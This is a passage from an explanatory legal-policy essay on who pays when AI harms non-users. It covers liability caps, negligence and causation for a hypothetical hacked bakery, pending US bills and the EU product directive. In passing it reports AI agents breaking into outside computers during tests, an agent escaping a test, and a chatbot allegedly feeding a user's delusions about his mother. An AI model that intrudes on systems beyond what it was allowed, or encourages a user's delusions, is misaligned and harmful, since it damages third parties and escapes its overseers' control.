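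Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Each nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. There are more than 90 of these reactors, so the total coverage is about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further help for the victims. After a serious accident, the companies also give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

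The arrangement has never faced a very large accident. Insurers paid roughly $70 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since the 2011 disaster, several times the American cap. A similar accident in the United States would exhaust the fund, and either the victims or the taxpayers would bear the remaining losses. The cap therefore subsidizes reactor owners, who do not have to take into account any harm above it.

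People living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court. Like non-users of AI, they faced a risk they had not accepted, and the law had limited what they could claim. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1978. It held that Congress could limit liability to encourage nuclear power, and that a guaranteed fund, with the promise of further help, was a fair substitute for the ordinary right to sue.

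Even if the liability cap is too low, it matters that Congress set it. An electricity company could not have limited its neighbours' claims through its customers' contracts, just as an AI developer cannot limit non-users' claims through its terms of service. A legislature can limit these claims because it has authority over people who never signed anything, and voters can press it to raise the cap.

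Congress requires a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor and lets government inspectors order a shutdown, rather than relying on liability to keep reactors safe. A liability fund for AI as large as the one for reactors would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster, so the case for a regulator would be at least as strong for AI.

### When liability does better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than the government does. It can also be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators have to inspect everyone. Regulation has an advantage when companies could not pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue them.

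Victims may not sue because they cannot tell who harmed them, or because each has lost too little. Nozick gives the example of a polluter that costs every American 20 cents. The total would be more than $60 million, but nobody would go to court over 20 cents. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public, which might also work for small, widespread harms from AI.

Liability works well when an AI agent deletes a company's records. The victim knows what it has lost, the developer can afford to pay, and the developer probably knows more than any official about how to prevent such deletions. Liability works less well for an engineered epidemic, because no developer could pay for the damage, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. The developer would still know more than the regulator about its own model, but that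 knowledge does little good if the developer has too little reason to act on it.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Shavell's considerations suggest that Weil is right about many ordinary accidents and the other three are right about catastrophes.

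Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little and companies can escape paying. A regulator could order the developer to install the $2 billion safeguard, and liability would give the developer a reason to take further precautions that the regulator had not thought of. Weil accepts that some safety rules may be useful, but he wants any law that creates them to explicitly preserve victims' right to sue a developer that has followed them.

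### Death and extinction

Relatives can sue after a death, but nobody can compensate the person who died. Weil notes that American courts usually award less for a death than the value regulators place on a life, largely because the awards leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

Nozick suggests a way for people to benefit from compensation for their own wrongful death while they are still alive. If the law set the payment for a wrongful death at $10 million, people could sell the right to that payment in advance to a company that collected such claims. For someone with a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, the right would be worth at most $10. They could spend the money straight away, but if they were then killed, that would be all they had received for their life. Nozick admits that this would not fully compensate the victims, and such a small sum would hardly compensate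 them at all.

No fund could cover deaths on a very large scale. At $10 million each, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The courts might also not be working after a disaster of that size.

If everyone died, no victim, court or company would be left, so nobody could sue. Nozick's scheme would fail too, since no one would buy a claim that they could never collect. Punitive damages for a near miss could still deter a developer from risking extinction. But at $10 million per death, the 8,000 expected deaths in Häggström's extinction example come to $80 billion. A developer worth $100 billion could pay no more than that in damages, so its expected damages would reach $80 billion only if the chance of a near miss were at least 80%. Even then, the money would go to the victims of the near miss, and the developer would have nothing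 to offer people in return for the risk of extinction itself.

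## What non-users can claim in law today

In most attacks involving AI so far, the victims have survived and the developers have stayed solvent, so a victim can at least try to sue. Suppose Ruth, who owns a bakery in California, has never used an AI system. A criminal abroad uses a developer's model to break into her computers and wipe her orders and accounts. The bakery closes for three weeks and loses $60,000 in sales. The police cannot find the criminal, so Ruth sues the developer. Eastland reports that there are few precedents on who must pay when AI agents cause harm, so her lawyer would have to build the case mostly from older law.

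### The contract she never signed

Terms of service usually limit what a developer owes its users, and often send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial. Contracts generally bind only the people who accept them, so neither clause applies to Ruth. Courts make exceptions, for example when someone claims the benefits of a contract they did not sign, but Ruth is not claiming anything the developer promised the criminal.

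A victim's position would be less secure if she had once opened an account with the AI developer, even for something unrelated such as asking for recipes. In 2024 Disney tried to send a widower's claim to arbitration after his wife died of an allergic reaction to a meal at a restaurant in one of its resorts. It argued that he had accepted an arbitration clause years earlier when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. An AI developer could try the same argument against a victim who had an account.

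Without a contract, Ruth has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between strangers. Courts once let many manufacturers escape negligence claims from anyone who had not bought the product directly from them. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in 1916. In 1969 California's Supreme Court let bystanders sue under strict liability for defective products, after a faulty car crossed the road and hit another car.

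Developers can still argue that a model is a service or a source of information, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but the victim in that case was a user. Ruth could also sue for negligence, which does not require a product.

### Whether the developer owed her any care

To win a negligence claim, Ruth must show that the developer had a duty to take care not to harm her. California law generally requires people to use reasonable care to avoid injuring others. But they generally don't have to protect someone from another person's crime unless they helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In 1976, for instance, the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have a duty to protect that person,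 even if that person isn't a patient.

Ruth would say that the developer created the danger by building a tool that can hack. The developer would reply that it had only failed to stop a criminal. Ruth could cite a 1975 case in which a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The victim had nothing to do with the contest, but the court held the station liable. However, the station had encouraged its listeners to hurry, whereas developers forbid hacking and try to block it.

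Judges also worry about how many people could sue. In 2016 California's Supreme Court allowed claims by people who fell ill because a worker they lived with had carried asbestos home, but it ruled out claims by anyone outside the household. Almost anyone with a computer could be in Ruth's position, so the wide spread of the risk could count against non-users in court, even though it makes their moral complaint more serious.

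One lawsuit directly raises the question of whether an AI company owes a duty to non-users. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. According to the estate, Adams never used ChatGPT.

### Whether the model made the difference

Ruth must also show that the break-in would probably not have happened without the model. If the criminal would have tried either way, and *p* and *q* are again the chances of success without and with the model, the probability that the model made the difference to a successful attack is roughly:

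(*q* − *p*) / *q*

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so Ruth needs this figure to be above one half, which means the model must have more than doubled the criminal's chance of success. Some courts have used the same test for drugs. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims that Bendectin had caused birth defects, because the parents' experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

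If the model raised the criminal's chance from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the figure is 95% and Ruth passes easily. If it multiplied the chance by only 1.4, the pooled estimate in Hong and colleagues' trial of biology novices, the figure would be about 29%. She and every other victim of such a model would then lose, even though more than a quarter of the successful attacks would not have happened without it.

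Ruth has a better argument if the model let the criminal attack more businesses. Suppose the criminal robbed 40 businesses but could have robbed only one without help. If each of the 40 was equally likely to be that one, Ruth would have had a 39 in 40 chance, or 97.5%, of escaping without the model's involvement.

The developer can still argue that the criminal's choice, not its own conduct, was the legal cause of her loss. A deliberate crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but it usually doesn't when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries cannot blame everything on the next burglar. Similarly, a developer whose tests showed that its model could hack small businesses would struggle to argue that the attack on the bakery was unforeseeable.

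If an AI agent had attacked the bakery on its own, the developer would have no criminal to blame, but might say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, or that the user who set it to work should pay.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

Ruth may not know which model the criminal used, so she may not know which developer to sue. The parties to an American lawsuit can demand documents from each other, a process called discovery, but a federal judge will dismiss a complaint before discovery if it contains too few facts to make the claim plausible. Ruth therefore needs some evidence before she can demand the developer's documents. That evidence might come from the criminal's chat logs, if the police find them, or from the developer, if it announces the misuse.

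A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have kept the criminal's requests, the model's answers and any warnings from its filters. Its lawyers may also want it to record its safety decisions. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert for companies, advises developers that test models with reduced safeguards to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. According to the alert, such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The record could also help a victim if it showed that staff knew about a flaw and went ahead anyway.

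If the criminal had downloaded the model and run it on a private computer, the developer would have no record of the attack. Ruth could still ask for the developer's test results, but she would find it much harder to prove what the model contributed.

### Lost sales

Ruth may recover nothing even if she proves all of this, because courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost many of their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2019 that the businesses could not claim their lost income in negligence, partly because it could find no workable line between businesses that should recover and those that should not.

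Ruth's lawyer could argue that the wiped files were damaged property, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Patients injured because an attack shut down a hospital's equipment would not face this obstacle. Existing law protects non-users' bodies better than their income, but most of the harm from hacking so far has been financial.

### When the developer's own agent breaks in

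The federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does cover financial loss. As Cohen and colleagues explain, any person who suffers damage or loss because of a violation may sue. The loss generally has to reach $5,000 within a year, and Ruth's easily does. However, the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software, so she could sue the criminal under it but not a developer whose only fault was careless design.

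Suppose instead that the developer's own agent broke into the bakery's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues think a victim could plausibly accuse the developer of recklessness if it had switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. They cite a section of the Act that covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage.

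That section may not fit such a case, because it requires an intentional entry, not just recklessness about the damage. A developer whose agent escaped from a test can say it never meant the agent to enter anyone else's computer.

Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and government computers in 1988, and a case in which Porsche allegedly damaged cars with a remote software update. Neither Morris nor Porsche intended the damage, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. These precedents don't settle how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, and no court has yet decided that question.

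### How Congress shielded gun makers

A legislature can also take away victims' claims. In 2001 New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. Other suits continued, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. Its supporters argued that an industry should not pay for harm that criminals cause.

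The Act has exceptions, including one for companies that cause harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on it to sue Remington over its advertising, and settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico tried to use the same exception against several American companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its claim in 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers had helped dealers break the law.

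Congress has given AI developers no such shield. Developers also have a weaker case for one than gun makers do, at least when they run a model on their own servers, because they can still refuse a dangerous request or close a suspicious account. A gun maker loses control of a gun once it is sold. A developer that lets people download its model is more like the gun maker.

### The administration's case for existing law

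The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability laws, which Ruth would have to use. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, believe these laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

For now, it is unclear to developers and victims under existing law who must pay. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product laws may be too weak. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise found there may be no clear-cut answer when an agent does the hacking. Judges can still apply old principles to new technology, as New York's did for cars in 1916, and they don't have to predict what models will do in five years, whereas a badly written statute could freeze the wrong rule in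 place.

This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a developer that expects years of argument over whether it owes anything has less reason to pay for safeguards now. Some victims will also settle for little or give up, since a small business such as a bakery can't afford a lawsuit long enough to set a precedent. The administration could partly address this by bringing test cases itself. Trump's order of June 2 told the attorney general to give priority to hacking cases that involve AI, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

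### Bills that would change who can sue

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for new AI rules at a hearing on September 30, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would protect both users and non-users, although *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) presents it mainly as a way for parents and consumers to sue. Under the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a developer would be strictly liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even to someone who had no contract with the developer. The bill covers foreseeable misuse and counts financial injury as harm. It would also let a court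 infer a defect from the circumstances, which would help victims who cannot see the developer's records.

Ruth might still fail because the only private plaintiffs the bill lists are individuals and classes of individuals, even though it defines harm broadly enough to include a company's losses. She could probably sue if she owned the bakery in her own name, but if the bakery were a company, it could not sue, and neither could Hugging Face.

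The bill also applies its design standard at the time the developer sells or distributes the product, which suits a released model better than one that escapes from a test. Its ban on unfair waivers in terms of service would help only users, since non-users have waived nothing. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects victims to have trouble proving causation and identifying a defect at the time of sale in systems that keep learning. The firm also questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that happened before it passed. As of June 2026, BillTrack50 had recorded no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

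Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7 that is aimed more directly at non-users. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and is meant to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm.

Hawley's newer bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would protect anyone whose computers an agent hacks, whether or not they use AI. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on October 1. According to the Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law to make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators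 would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could no longer escape liability just because it had not intended the break-in. This would close the main gap in current law for victims of agents. But negligence is a harsh basis for criminal punishment, since a small developer could be prosecuted for overlooking something that a larger one would have found. To help victims such as Ruth win damages, the bill would have to override the existing bar on claims about negligently designed software.

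Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would instead make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and explain the product's known weaknesses to professionals. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and a developer could lose it by failing to update the documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault.

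The professional is the user here and would learn more about the product. The client, who is often a non-user, would lose a claim against the developer because of documents they may never have read. If an engineer relied on an AI system's faulty calculation and a footbridge collapsed, the developer could also be immune from claims by passers-by underneath.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) stresses that the bill does not give AI blanket immunity and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. That would help a patient whose doctor had been careless and had enough insurance, but not one whose doctor had reasonably trusted a model with a hidden flaw. Ruth's claim would survive, since her attacker was not a professional serving a client. The bill was still in committee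 in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

Like the bills on model release, these proposals will lapse in January unless they pass first. In November, Democrats won control of the next Congress, which may give Trahan's draft a better chance than Lummis's bill.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen some non-users' legal claims. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone who suffers covered harm from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the developer was at fault, whether or not they bought or used the product. Terms of service cannot remove this right.

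The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A criminal's part in the attack does not reduce what the developer owes the victim if a defect also contributed.

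Only human beings can claim, though, and only for certain kinds of harm. These include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A European Ruth would get nothing for her business accounts or lost sales, but a family could claim for photographs the same criminal had wiped.

The family would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts will ask how much safety the public is entitled to expect, including against foreseeable misuse, so a model that helps a hacker is not automatically defective. Developers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Models already on the market generally remain under the old rules, and a model in internal testing has not been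 placed on the market.

### A lawsuit to stop a risk

Nearly all of these rules help only after someone has suffered harm. On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court to act before then. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the five defendants from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

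The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

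The plaintiffs ask for an order rather than money partly because the Unfair Competition Law does not allow private plaintiffs to win damages. The deeper reason is that the worst harm they fear has not happened, and nobody could pay for it if it did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares, in which the company warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. It also quotes the companies' chief executives on the dangers of AI. Such statements could make it hard for the companies to argue that the risk is imaginary, though they do not prove that the risk is large.

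Asking for an order avoids several of Ruth's difficulties, since the nonprofits don't have to trace a past attack to a particular model or put a price on the damage. But since 2004, private plaintiffs bringing this kind of claim have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so being at risk is not enough. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. An ordinary non-user who is only afraid of an epidemic probably could not sue.

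Courts have sometimes stopped a danger before it hurt anyone. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical-waste site and remove the waste, because experts had shown that serious harm was highly probable. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held that two men could not sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because their fear that it might destroy the Earth was too speculative. State courts in California do not have to follow the federal rule on who may sue, but a judge there would still want evidence that the harm was likely. Unlike the collider's opponents, the nonprofits can point to break-ins that have already happened, but these are much better evidence of further hacking than of extinction.

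Swenson reported that the companies did not immediately comment. According to Bot Mutiny, none had filed a response by November 13, and no court had ruled on the claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so none had to answer before December 12.

The judge may decide that the question belongs to lawmakers, because California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. An order to freeze development would affect people far beyond California, including patients who might benefit from a new model. Although the court would be applying a statute passed by an elected legislature, the legislators who wrote it decades ago were thinking about dishonest business and never considered how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept.
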